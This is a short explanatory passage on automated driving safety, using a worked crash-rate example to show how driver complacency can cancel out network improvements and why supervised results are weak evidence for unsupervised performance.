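crashes per km = dangerous errors per km × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Suppose a network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km and the driver fails to correct one in 100. The car crashes once every 100,000 km. Now suppose an update makes these errors ten times rarer, at one every 10,000 km, but drivers pay less attention because they rarely have to intervene, and fail to correct one in ten. The car still crashes once every 100,000 km.

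An approval authority therefore needs evidence about drivers as well as the network, including whether they watch the road, notice errors and have time to react. ETSC, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway jointly proposed that an ADS, which drives without supervision, should escalate its warnings when a person is slow to take over, and bring the car to a safe state if that person is still not ready.

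Good results with a supervising driver are also weak evidence of how the same network would perform without one. In the example, removing the driver would raise the crash rate of the improved car tenfold, to one crash every 10,000 km.
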